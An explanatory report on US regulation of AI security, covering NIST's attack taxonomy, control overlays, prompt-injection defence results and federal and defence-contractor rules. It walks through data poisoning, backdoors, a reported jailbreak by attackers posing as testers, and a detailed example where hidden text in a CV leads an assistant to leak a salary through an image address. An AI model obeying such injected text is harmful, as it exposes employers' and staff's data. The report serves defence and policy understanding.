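# How US regulators treat the cybersecurity, privacy and national security risks of AI systems

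## What do US regulators count as a security risk in an AI system?

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act defines artificial intelligence (AI) as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Most federal documents use this definition, which covers chatbots, credit-scoring programs and software that helps analysts sort satellite images. The United States has no general statute on the security of such systems. Agencies rely instead on laws that Congress passed for other purposes, including those on computer crime, consumer protection, trade secrets, export control and government purchasing, and on technical standards that are voluntary for most companies. They have four main concerns: that someone will steal or copy a valuable model, that a system will expose people's data, that attackers will use AI as a tool, and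 that the country will come to depend on suppliers the government does not trust.

### The three aims of security

Computer security has three classic aims: confidentiality (only authorised people can read something), integrity (nobody changes it without authority) and availability (it works when users need it). US agencies have applied these aims to AI more or less unchanged, but an AI system has more to protect than an ordinary database: the model, the data used to train it or processed by it, and the service that a company builds on top.

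For a model, confidentiality mostly means keeping the weights secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. A company cannot undo the theft of weights the way it can change a stolen password. The data to protect include the training records, some of which a model may later repeat word for word, and whatever users type or upload. Attackers can sometimes get the weights or data without breaking in. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes security standards, publishes a voluntary guide called the AI Risk Management Framework. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists among the common concerns the "exfiltration of models, training data, or other intellectual property through AI system endpoints". Endpoints are the ordinary connections through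 which customers send questions and receive answers.

Integrity fails when someone changes what a system does without permission. An attacker could edit the weights, or could act earlier and less noticeably by adding bad examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. The result may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a certain trigger. The service is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile text makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. For example, if an assistant reads a customer's email and one message contains an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger, the assistant may forward them, even though nobody has broken into anything. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text, and has no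 fully reliable way to distinguish them.

Availability can fail when a flood of requests brings a service down or someone destroys the data that a developer needs for retraining. A less familiar risk with AI is that the developer can alter or withdraw a model, since most customers only rent access to it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off a system they depend on.

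The same memorandum, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, defines "AI security" as "the application of appropriate protection mechanisms across the AI technology stack", "from design through deployment", to ensure "the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems". The stack includes chips, servers, cloud services and networks, the pipelines that collect and label data, the models, and the applications built for particular uses. AI security therefore covers both a burglary at a data centre and a poisoned label in a training set. The definition applies only within the memorandum, which is addressed to national security agencies, but NIST defines a secure AI system in nearly the same terms.

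Both definitions concern what can happen to a system and barely cover what people can do with one. A criminal who pays for a subscription and has the model write malicious code leaves the model's confidentiality, integrity and availability intact, yet regulators plainly count this as a security risk. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, interprets Executive Order 14409 as treating AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". The order, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary review of powerful models. Much of the difficulty in US policy arises because the same model can both need protection and be something others need protection from.

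### What "trusted AI" means

Government documents also use the terms "trusted AI" and "trustworthy AI" for a system that people have grounds to rely on. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, and security is only part of the list. The system is valid and reliable, meaning that it gives correct results consistently, and it is safe for people, property and the environment. It is secure and resilient, and it protects privacy. Its makers are accountable for it and open about it. It is explainable, so that people can understand how and why it reaches a result. It also treats people fairly, and its operators keep harmful bias in check. Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics, because a system that gives wrong answers is no use even if it is secure.

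Two of the seven directly concern security and privacy. "Secure and resilient" covers the three aims above and the ability to withstand an unexpected event, or at least to fail gracefully. "Privacy-enhanced" covers more than confidentiality. NIST describes privacy as a matter of autonomy, identity and dignity, and warns that an AI system can infer private facts about a person or identify an anonymous person. This harm is hard to fit into data breach laws because the system produces the sensitive information itself, without any record leaking.

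NIST's framework sets no passing score and leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. According to the framework, improving one characteristic of a trustworthy system can weaken another. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are sparse. Under the framework, a highly secure but unfair system is also undesirable. A company can therefore truthfully say that it followed the framework in deciding what to check, but not that NIST has declared its product trustworthy. NIST is now revising this first version of the framework.

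National security agencies work from a shorter list. The White House memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability means being able to monitor and correct it. The list leaves out explainability. A separate passage addresses civil liberties by forbidding unlawful surveillance and the embedding of "ideological bias". A hospital and an intelligence agency may therefore mean different things when they ask for trusted AI.

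### Four risks

The first of the four concerns is the theft or copying of models. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to approved researchers, appeared on the message board 4chan about a week after release. People with ordinary access to a model can also copy it by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. NSPM-11 directs agencies to help willing companies defend themselves against "malicious distillation attacks".

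Data exposure often has ordinary causes, such as software bugs. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI said it might also have revealed some subscribers' payment details.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations. The group got past the model's safeguards partly by posing as security testers. This was a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

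An untrusted supplier looks like a different case, because the government acts before anyone has shown harm. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2026 it also assessed GLM-5.2 from another Chinese company, Z.ai, according to NIST's announcements. The centre's remit includes looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Such an assessment is not in itself a finding that a backdoor exists.

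One of these risks can lead to another. A thief who has a model's weights can remove the safeguards and give the model to attackers, and a foreign company that distils an American model may sell the copy back to American customers at a lower price. But the law treats these risks separately. Trade secret law covers the theft, computer crime law covers the attack, and procurement rules cover the supplier, each with its own agency and standard of proof.

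### What binds whom

A newcomer to US policy has to tell apart five kinds of document that news reports tend to run together.

A statute is a law that Congress has passed, normally with the president's signature. It binds whomever it addresses, and courts enforce it. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a power that a statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft and inviting comments. It also has the force of law, but a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded that power.

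An executive order is a directive from the president to officials of the executive branch. Each order has a number, and Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains that it appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites the authority on which the president relies. By itself it binds only agencies, but it can reach companies indirectly, through government contracts or through a statute that gives the president power over private business. The next president can cancel it quickly. A presidential memorandum works similarly, with fewer formalities, and parts of it may be secret. NSPM-11, for example, calls for a classified annex. It also states, as executive orders routinely do, that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that thinks an agency has ignored the memorandum cannot use it as grounds to sue.

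Voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework, carry no penalty on their own. They become binding on a company when a contract or regulation requires the company to meet them.

With those forms in mind, the powers of the main bodies look like this.

| Body | What it can do about AI security | Compel or advise |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISI | Writes standards; tests models, by agreement with US developers | Advises |
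| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issues binding directives to civilian federal agencies; gives warnings and tools to companies and states | Compels civilian agencies; mainly advises everyone else |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Secures national security systems; helps willing AI companies through its AI Security Center | Compels operators of those systems; advises companies |
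| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Requires licences for exports of sensitive goods and technology | Compels |
| Justice Department | Prosecutes hacking, fraud and trade secret theft; restricts transfers of bulk personal data to certain countries | Compels |
| Federal Trade Commission | Acts against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including careless data security | Compels |
| Defense Department | Puts security terms into contracts; can drop or exclude suppliers | Compels its contractors |
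| Sector regulators, such as those for banking and health | Enforce security and privacy rules within one industry | Compel the firms they supervise |
| States | Pass and enforce their own privacy, data breach and AI laws | Compel |

CAISI and the NSA know the most about what the strongest models can do, but neither can order a private developer to change its models. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department can take a company to court, but generally after something has gone wrong. The main exception is BIS, which can require a licence before an export takes place.

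Coordination has lately moved towards the intelligence services. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The states' role is less settled. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order as protection against "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime resulting from varying State laws". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can tell federal lawyers to challenge one in court, and the law stands unless they win.

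### From safety to security

Federal policy used to have a wider focus than these four risks. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered discrimination, consumer harm and effects on workers as well as security. It also used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump rescinded it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute, a NIST unit created under Biden, into CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from its name.

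The Congressional Research Service describes Executive Order 14409 as continuing "an apparent shift in focus" from AI safety to AI security. Its example of safety is building human values into a system, and its example of security is protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The word "apparent" is fair, because the same briefing points out that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble tasks in the 2023 order, which Trump rescinded, and a demand for "steerable" and "controllable" military AI is hard to distinguish from what many researchers would call safety. Still, the change of emphasis matters because security policy focuses on adversaries. Damage that an AI system does without the involvement of a thief, hacker or hostile supplier fits awkwardly into the present scheme, but had a more obvious place in the 2023 order.

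The method has also changed, from compulsory reporting to requests. When asked about guardrails in September 2026, Trump spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and named the Justice Department and the FBI as the bodies that could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). But the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) that had shown advanced hacking ability, according to the Congressional Research Service.

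### "Super Intelligence"

Executive Order 14434, of 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged and uses the existing statutory definition of AI for the new term. "Super Intelligence" therefore covers the same systems as "AI" did, including a bank's fraud filter.

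AI developers typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The federal government uses the word differently, so a federal guideline on "SI security" is about ordinary present-day systems, despite its title.

NIST has adopted the new term in current work but has not changed older documents. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and on 20 October NIST renamed a set of draft security guidelines *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Other departments are less consistent. Giella found a State Department page that announced a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep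 the old term, so a company may have to answer to a federal office and a state office about the same program, which the first calls SI and the second calls AI.

For now the difference is only in wording, but that may change. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) notes that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to the existing references to AI. Only Congress can enact such a definition. If it chose one narrower or broader than the current wording, the reach of every statute that relies on that wording could change.

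## How do government standards turn AI risks into security controls?

NIST turns AI risks into security measures in three steps. It names the attacks in a taxonomy, sets goals for organisations in a profile, and picks specific safeguards in documents called overlays. As of December 2026, only the taxonomy is final. The profile is a preliminary draft, and only an outline of one overlay is available. Organisations can also use the general catalogue of safeguards that the overlays will adapt, which NIST wrote for all kinds of computer systems.

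### Naming the attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST document AI 100-2, classifies attacks on AI systems by what the attacker wants and controls, how much the attacker knows, and when the attack takes place. It treats predictive AI, which sorts things or forecasts events, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Each class of attack has an identifier that other documents can cite.

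In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the model's input, not the model itself. Researchers have changed stop signs so that a vision system classified them as speed limit signs. The change can be too small for a person to notice.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content with bad examples. An attacker can also tamper with a model directly and offer it to others. Researchers have found that a backdoor planted this way can survive further training by the people who adopt the model.

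Privacy attacks extract information. An attacker may work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, reconstruct the record, or learn about the model's design and weights from its answers. Security specialists normally call this last attack a breach of confidentiality, but researchers in this field use "privacy" for attacks on both the training data and the model.

NIST applies the category of misuse only to generative AI. Misuse covers attempts to get around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its output, as in a jailbreak. This partly fills the gap in the official definitions of AI security. A criminal who tricks a model into writing malicious code now counts as an attacker, but one who gets useful help without tricking it still does not.

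The taxonomy leaves out ordinary hacking of the computers that run a model, as well as errors that involve no attacker. It also gives no guidance on how much risk an organisation should accept.

### Outcomes, controls and overlays

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in 2024, lists outcomes that an organisation should reach but doesn't prescribe how to reach them. Under outcome PR.AA-05, for example, an organisation sets access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and gives nobody more access than their work requires (the principle of least privilege). The framework groups the outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

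A control is a safeguard that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can check. NIST's catalogue of controls, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, has more than a thousand entries, including optional additions called enhancements. Control AC-6, for example, applies least privilege, which means that users and the programs acting for them get only the access they need. Some controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. Federal law makes the catalogue compulsory for federal agencies' systems.

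An overlay adapts the catalogue of controls to one kind of system. Its writers can select controls, modify them, fill in values they leave blank and add guidance, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains. A manager can use an outcome to set a goal, and an engineer can use a control to meet it. The overlay saves the engineer from working out which of a thousand controls matter for a chatbot.

The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies each of the framework's outcomes to AI under three aims. "Secure" means protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" means using AI to improve its defences, and "Thwart" means resisting attackers who use AI. For each outcome and aim, the draft gives notes and a proposed priority from 1 (highest) to 3. It also lists the SP 800-53 controls that support each outcome.

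PR.AA-05 has priority 1 under Secure and Thwart and priority 2 under Defend. Physical access to equipment has only priority 3 under Secure. For much of the framework, there is no AI-specific advice, only a note that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The advice on incident plans is more specific. An organisation should be ready to cut off a misbehaving model's access to data and tools, and to restore earlier versions of the model and the code around it.

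The overlays should then supply the detail. NIST (2026) set out the method in an annotated outline in January. Its staff match the attacks in the taxonomy to controls, note which of those controls a system of moderate importance should already have, and tailor them to the use in question. They plan to cover five uses:

- generative AI, such as an office assistant
- predictive AI
- a single AI agent, meaning a system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human supervision
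- several agents working together
- the development of AI systems

The outline covers only predictive AI, with two examples: a system that forecasts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants' CVs. It goes through eleven sample controls without rewording any of their requirements. The control on scanning for weaknesses leaves the timing blank, and the outline fills it in with scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model and at intervals that depend on risk. All the other tailoring is explanatory text. For instance, the note on AC-6 extends least privilege to AI agents and suggests giving training systems and monitoring agents separate identities. Eleven controls are too few to show what the finished overlays will look like, but they suggest that NIST expects to explain its existing controls more than change them.

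### An example: the CV and the salary record

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions by searching internal files. A job applicant sends in a CV with a line of white text on a white background, which instructs the assistant to find the finance director's salary record and add the figure to the web address of an image on the applicant's server. A recruiter saves the CV and asks the assistant for a summary. The assistant reads the hidden line, finds the record and includes the image in its answer. The summary looks ordinary to the recruiter, but when the recruiter's computer loads the image, it sends the full address, including the salary, to the applicant's server.

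Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations of each part of this trick, including hidden instructions and leaks through images. In their taxonomy, the attack is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). It is indirect because the applicant never uses the assistant and only plants text for it to read. The result is a privacy compromise they call "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039), because the assistant leaks information from files it has permission to open.

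The most relevant outcome in the profile is PR.AA-05, which covers access permissions. Megas and colleagues link it to several controls, including AC-3 and AC-6. An overlay for generative AI should complete the mapping from AI risks to controls, but NIST has not published one. The other controls in this table come from NIST's outline for predictive AI.

| Control | Effect in the example | How it can fail |
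|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | The file system refuses to open the salary record for a recruiter who has no right to see it | The assistant uses its own account, which can open everything |
| AC-6, least privilege | The recruitment assistant has no access to the salary folder | A payroll assistant needs that folder |
| SI-10, input validation | A check on incoming files may find the hidden text | An instruction in visible, ordinary English looks like any other sentence |
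| SI-15, output filtering | A filter removes the image or the salary figure from the answer | The injected text tells the assistant to disguise the figure |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | The network blocks the connection to the applicant's server | The attacker uses a website that the company allows |
| SI-4(2), automated monitoring | An alert shows that a request about a CV led to a search of salary records | The record may have left before anyone reads the alert |

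AC-3, AC-6 and SC-7(10) can work even if the model fully follows the injected instructions, because ordinary software enforces them. SI-10 and SI-15 are weaker against injection because they depend on recognising harmful text among harmless text. None of these controls is new, which supports NIST's decision to build on the existing catalogue. But the strongest ones limit what the assistant can reach, which makes it less useful to companies that buy such assistants largely to search everything.

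### Guidance from CISA and the NSA

CISA and the NSA have issued shorter and more practical advice. In May 2025 they published *AI Data Security* with the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers three risks: unreliable data sources, deliberate tampering with data, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually diverge from the data it was trained on. It recommends recording where data came from, encrypting them, controlling access, and using digital signatures to detect changes.

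Signatures would not have helped much with the CV, because they show only who sent a file and that nobody has altered it since. A malicious CV from a real applicant would pass both tests. A more useful recommendation here is the agencies' advice to organisations in general to treat an AI system's output as being as sensitive as the data that went into it. A company that followed this advice would handle an answer that drew on salary records as carefully as the records themselves.

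### Work on agents in 2026

An office assistant that can send emails or change files is an agent, and a successful injection against it can do more than leak a record. NIST's work on agents in 2026 has mostly been gathering views and planning. In January, CAISI published a request for information on agent security (NIST, 2026), which drew more than 500 responses, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats, that security worries hold back their use, and that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

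A separate NIST project is exploring how to use existing login standards to tell AI agents from people, link each agent to the person it works for and log what it does. If an agent works under an employee's login, the company may be unable to prove later whether the employee or the agent took an action. CAISI's voluntary testing also covers American companies' agents.

### What is final and what is still a draft

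| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and SP 800-53 | Final |
| AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks | Final since March 2025; NIST intends to update it |
| *AI Data Security*, from CISA, the NSA and partners | Final since May 2025 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), now the Cyber SI Profile | Preliminary draft of December 2025 |
| Overlay method (IR 8605) and predictive AI overlay (8605A) | Annotated outline of January 2026 |
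| Overlays for generative AI (8605B), developers (8605C) and agents (8605D) | Planned |
| Summary of responses on agent security (AI 800-5) | Published in May 2026; it reports comments and sets no standard |

NIST is behind schedule on both the overlays and the profile. It first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target for the first two volumes to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page still had only the outline and an earlier concept paper. In December 2025, NIST planned to release the next draft of the profile during 2026, but its *Cyber AI Profile* page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

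### Why NIST builds on old controls

NIST's main reason for extending SP 800-53 is that AI systems largely need the same controls as any other software. They run on ordinary servers and networks, and an attacker who can break into those doesn't need to manipulate the model through prompts. NIST also gave participants practical reasons in May 2026. Many organisations already know the catalogue and may already apply it, the controls are flexible enough to fit AI, and auditors can reuse existing procedures for checking them. When NIST (2025) introduced the project, it said that security teams would not have to start from scratch.

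NIST has not ruled out new controls, and in its January outline it invites suggestions for any that SP 800-53 lacks. According to the outline, an organisation using the overlay should already have a security programme, a process for managing risk and the standard set of controls for a system of moderate importance. A small firm that has none of these cannot start with the overlay.

### What commenters found missing

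People have asked NIST for more on agents at every stage. Commenters on the profile's first concept paper raised the subject, according to the summary NIST (2025) gave at a workshop that April. At the second workshop, in January 2026, participants said that agents might need special treatment under all three aims, according to NIST. In May, NIST presented three ways to add agents to the profile: a separate section, notes throughout, or changes to selected outcomes. However, NIST plans to release the overlay for agents last.

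Participants at the January workshop also wanted more examples and use cases, but they asked NIST to avoid guidelines so specific that new technology would soon make them obsolete. They described testing AI systems as a common difficulty and discussed whether performance measures, certification and benchmarks could help. They did not settle who should be accountable when an AI system's security fails. Some suggested an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of what went into a system, so that a buyer could check its origins. NIST received more than 1,400 comments at the workshop and during the public comment period, which helps explain the delay.

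The responses on agent security were more technical. The most common requests, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), included a profile or overlay for agents, limited credentials for each agent, monitoring with a way to undo mistakes, and a "deterministic" layer of enforcement. This is ordinary software that checks each action against fixed rules, regardless of the model's output. It could, for example, block an agent from sending any file outside the company without a person's approval. Cybersecurity Dive reported that industry groups also wanted NIST to publish reference implementations, which are working examples that others can copy.

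The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that existing frameworks do not fully address AI agents because attackers can target the agent as well as the systems around it (FDD, 2026). This argument is partly compatible with NIST's approach, since better access rules can limit what a hijacked agent does but cannot prevent the hijacking.

### How well defences against prompt injection hold

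Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types database commands into a form. Programmers learned to prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no equivalent separation. Developers can train a model to give some sources more authority than others, mark untrusted text or use a second model to look for attacks. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current measures do not fully protect against every technique. They also point out that no security proofs exist for the widely used machine learning methods, whereas designers of encryption can often prove that a system is secure under stated conditions. Developers therefore have to judge a defence against prompt injection by how well it has worked in tests so far.

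Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. In January 2025 the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, reported tests of an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11 per cent of cases, while new attacks that the testers developed for that model succeeded in 81 per cent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

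Later models are harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition with about 272,000 attempts against thirteen models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent against the least resistant. Even a 0.5 per cent rate is a lot when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an applicant who sent 200 CVs, each containing an attack, would have about a 63 per cent chance that at least one would work.

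These figures are hard to turn into controls that auditors can check. An auditor can confirm that a company has installed a filter on its assistant's output, but not how often a patient attacker will get past it, and that rate may change when the supplier updates the model. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest designing systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed. They suggest, for example, using several models with different permissions. In the CV example, one model could read the CV with no access to other files and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as years of experience. A second model, which can search the company's records, would see only the form. The hidden instruction could still make the first model fill in the form wrongly, but that model couldn't leak a salary record because it would have no access to one.

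## Which existing cybersecurity rules bind organisations that use AI?

Most of the security rules that apply to AI are older laws that impose a general duty on organisations to assess the risks to their information, take reasonable measures against those risks, and reassess them when their technology changes. When an organisation adopts AI, this duty extends to the AI system without new legislation. The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), for instance, dates from 2003 and does not mention AI, but a hospital that lets a chatbot summarise patient records must still assess the risks to those records.

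An organisation's cybersecurity duties depend on what kind of organisation it is or what data it holds. For example, a supermarket that uses AI to plan deliveries may fall outside the rules for government, defence, finance and health, and be subject only to the Federal Trade Commission's general powers and state law.

### Federal agencies

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires each agency to protect its information in proportion to the harm a breach would cause. It also covers systems that contractors run for the agency. Before a system goes live, the agency rates it as low, moderate or high impact, takes the matching set of controls from SP 800-53 (287 of them for a moderate system), adjusts the set and tests the result. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and sign an authorisation to operate.

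AI systems need this authorisation like any others. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), confirmed this in a footnote to OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). OMB sets management policy for agencies.

NIST's standard set of controls for a moderate system includes four of the six that could limit the attack on the salary record described earlier. The other two, which filter a system's output and block the removal of data, are in none of the standard sets, so an agency will have them only if its staff decide that the risk justifies adding them. NIST's planned overlay for generative AI could make that decision easier.

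M-25-21 adds duties for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment that covers privacy, among other things. If the supplier will not show the agency the model or its code, the agency can test the system by sending queries and studying the answers. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and small pilot projects are exempt. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.

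In the memorandum, Vought advised agencies to assess whether a model might reveal details of the data used to develop it. Their contracts should also stop suppliers from training commercial products on government data without express permission.

Most agencies access large AI models through a cloud service, so the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies. FedRAMP reviews a cloud service's security once so that each agency doesn't have to start from the beginning, but an agency must still authorise its own use. FedRAMP (2025) says that a 2022 statute and a later OMB memorandum "patched" FISMA by giving the programme explicit authority over how agencies assess, authorise and monitor cloud services.

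In August 2025 FedRAMP, which is housed in the General Services Administration (GSA), opened a priority route for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely (GSA, 2025). A supplier must show demand within government and be able to meet the requirements of 20x, a faster pilot process, within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, and the stated reasons included a guarantee of data separation. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) said that suppliers would no longer need an agency to sponsor them before entering the process, and that the first three authorisations were expected in January 2026.

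Those authorisations were at the Low level, which is for systems where a breach would do limited harm. An agency would need stronger assurance before putting medical files or police records into such a service.

OMB has meanwhile given agencies more discretion over ordinary software. Under a 2022 policy, suppliers had to attest that they followed secure development practices. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) rescinded that policy as burdensome and left each agency to set requirements based on its own view of the risk. Agencies may still ask for the attestation, or for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The memorandum does not mention AI, but it affects AI products because they contain ordinary software.

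Under FISMA, inspectors general evaluate their agencies' security every year, and an official can refuse or withdraw a system's authorisation. The law carries no fines, but a supplier that loses an authorisation can lose the agency as a customer.

### Defence contractors

Companies that work for the Defense Department take on security duties through their contracts. The main clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, comes from the department's purchasing regulation, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). It requires contractors to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings of a weapon part. Contractors that hold CUI must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a shorter standard based on SP 800-53 for organisations outside government.

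The first of those requirements limits access to authorised users, their devices and "processes acting on behalf of authorized users". An AI agent that searches an engineer's files is such a process, so the requirement covers it even though nobody had such agents in mind. The clause also limits which AI services a contractor can use. If an engineer pastes a controlled drawing into a cloud-based chatbot, the drawing goes to an outside provider, which must meet security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate level, so a Low authorisation is not enough.

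For years, contractors mostly checked their own compliance. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was supposed to introduce independent checks. In Phase I, which began in November 2025, most contractors still assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, Phase II would have required many of those that hold CUI to pass an assessment by an independent firm before winning a contract. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department suspended Phase II on 13 July 2026, saying that CMMC imposed "significant and often prohibitive burdens". ("DOW" is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The department estimates that an independent assessment costs about $105,000 and that meeting the underlying requirements costs a small business a further $148,200 in the first year. The suspension does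 not reduce the cost of meeting those requirements.

Contractors must still meet all 110 requirements, post a score in a government database and have a senior official affirm compliance every year. The department can also evaluate contractors itself. A false affirmation can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, with triple damages and a penalty for each false claim. The act covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lies, and employees who report a false claim can share in the money recovered. Fuentes and colleagues therefore argue that the suspension increases contractors' legal risk, because a company no longer gets an outside assessor's record to support its affirmation.

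MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that included reporting an inflated self-assessment score. It had reported 104 out of a possible 110, but a consultant it later hired put the score at minus 142.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked how to reform CMMC, and that over half supported the pause. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited advanced AI threats and called for a more dynamic scheme that relies less on point-in-time assessments. Her criticism is fair for AI, because a CMMC certificate lasts three years and a supplier may replace the model behind an assistant several times in that period.

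The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's assessors, disagrees with the pause. Its chief executive, Travis, argued in *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance* that nothing can substitute for outside verification and that self-assessment has already failed. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in more assessments, but the MORSECORP scores support its argument. In December 2026 a Florida assessment firm sued over the pause, alleging that the department had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*).

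Other departments may soon impose similar duties. A proposed rule, updated in June 2026, would extend requirements derived from SP 800-171 to contractors that hold CUI for any federal agency.

### The defence act's AI framework

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, orders the defence department to develop a security framework specifically for the AI systems it acquires. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, the theft or exposure of systems and data, insider threats, and counterfeit parts. The department must then change the DFARS, or take similar action, to make companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it follow the framework.

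Section 1513 covers model weights, source code, training data, the methods used to build a system and the software used to evaluate it. A contractor's weights may not count as CUI, in which case the 110 requirements under the CUI clause do not specifically protect them, but the new framework would. For the most capable systems, the framework's strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems.

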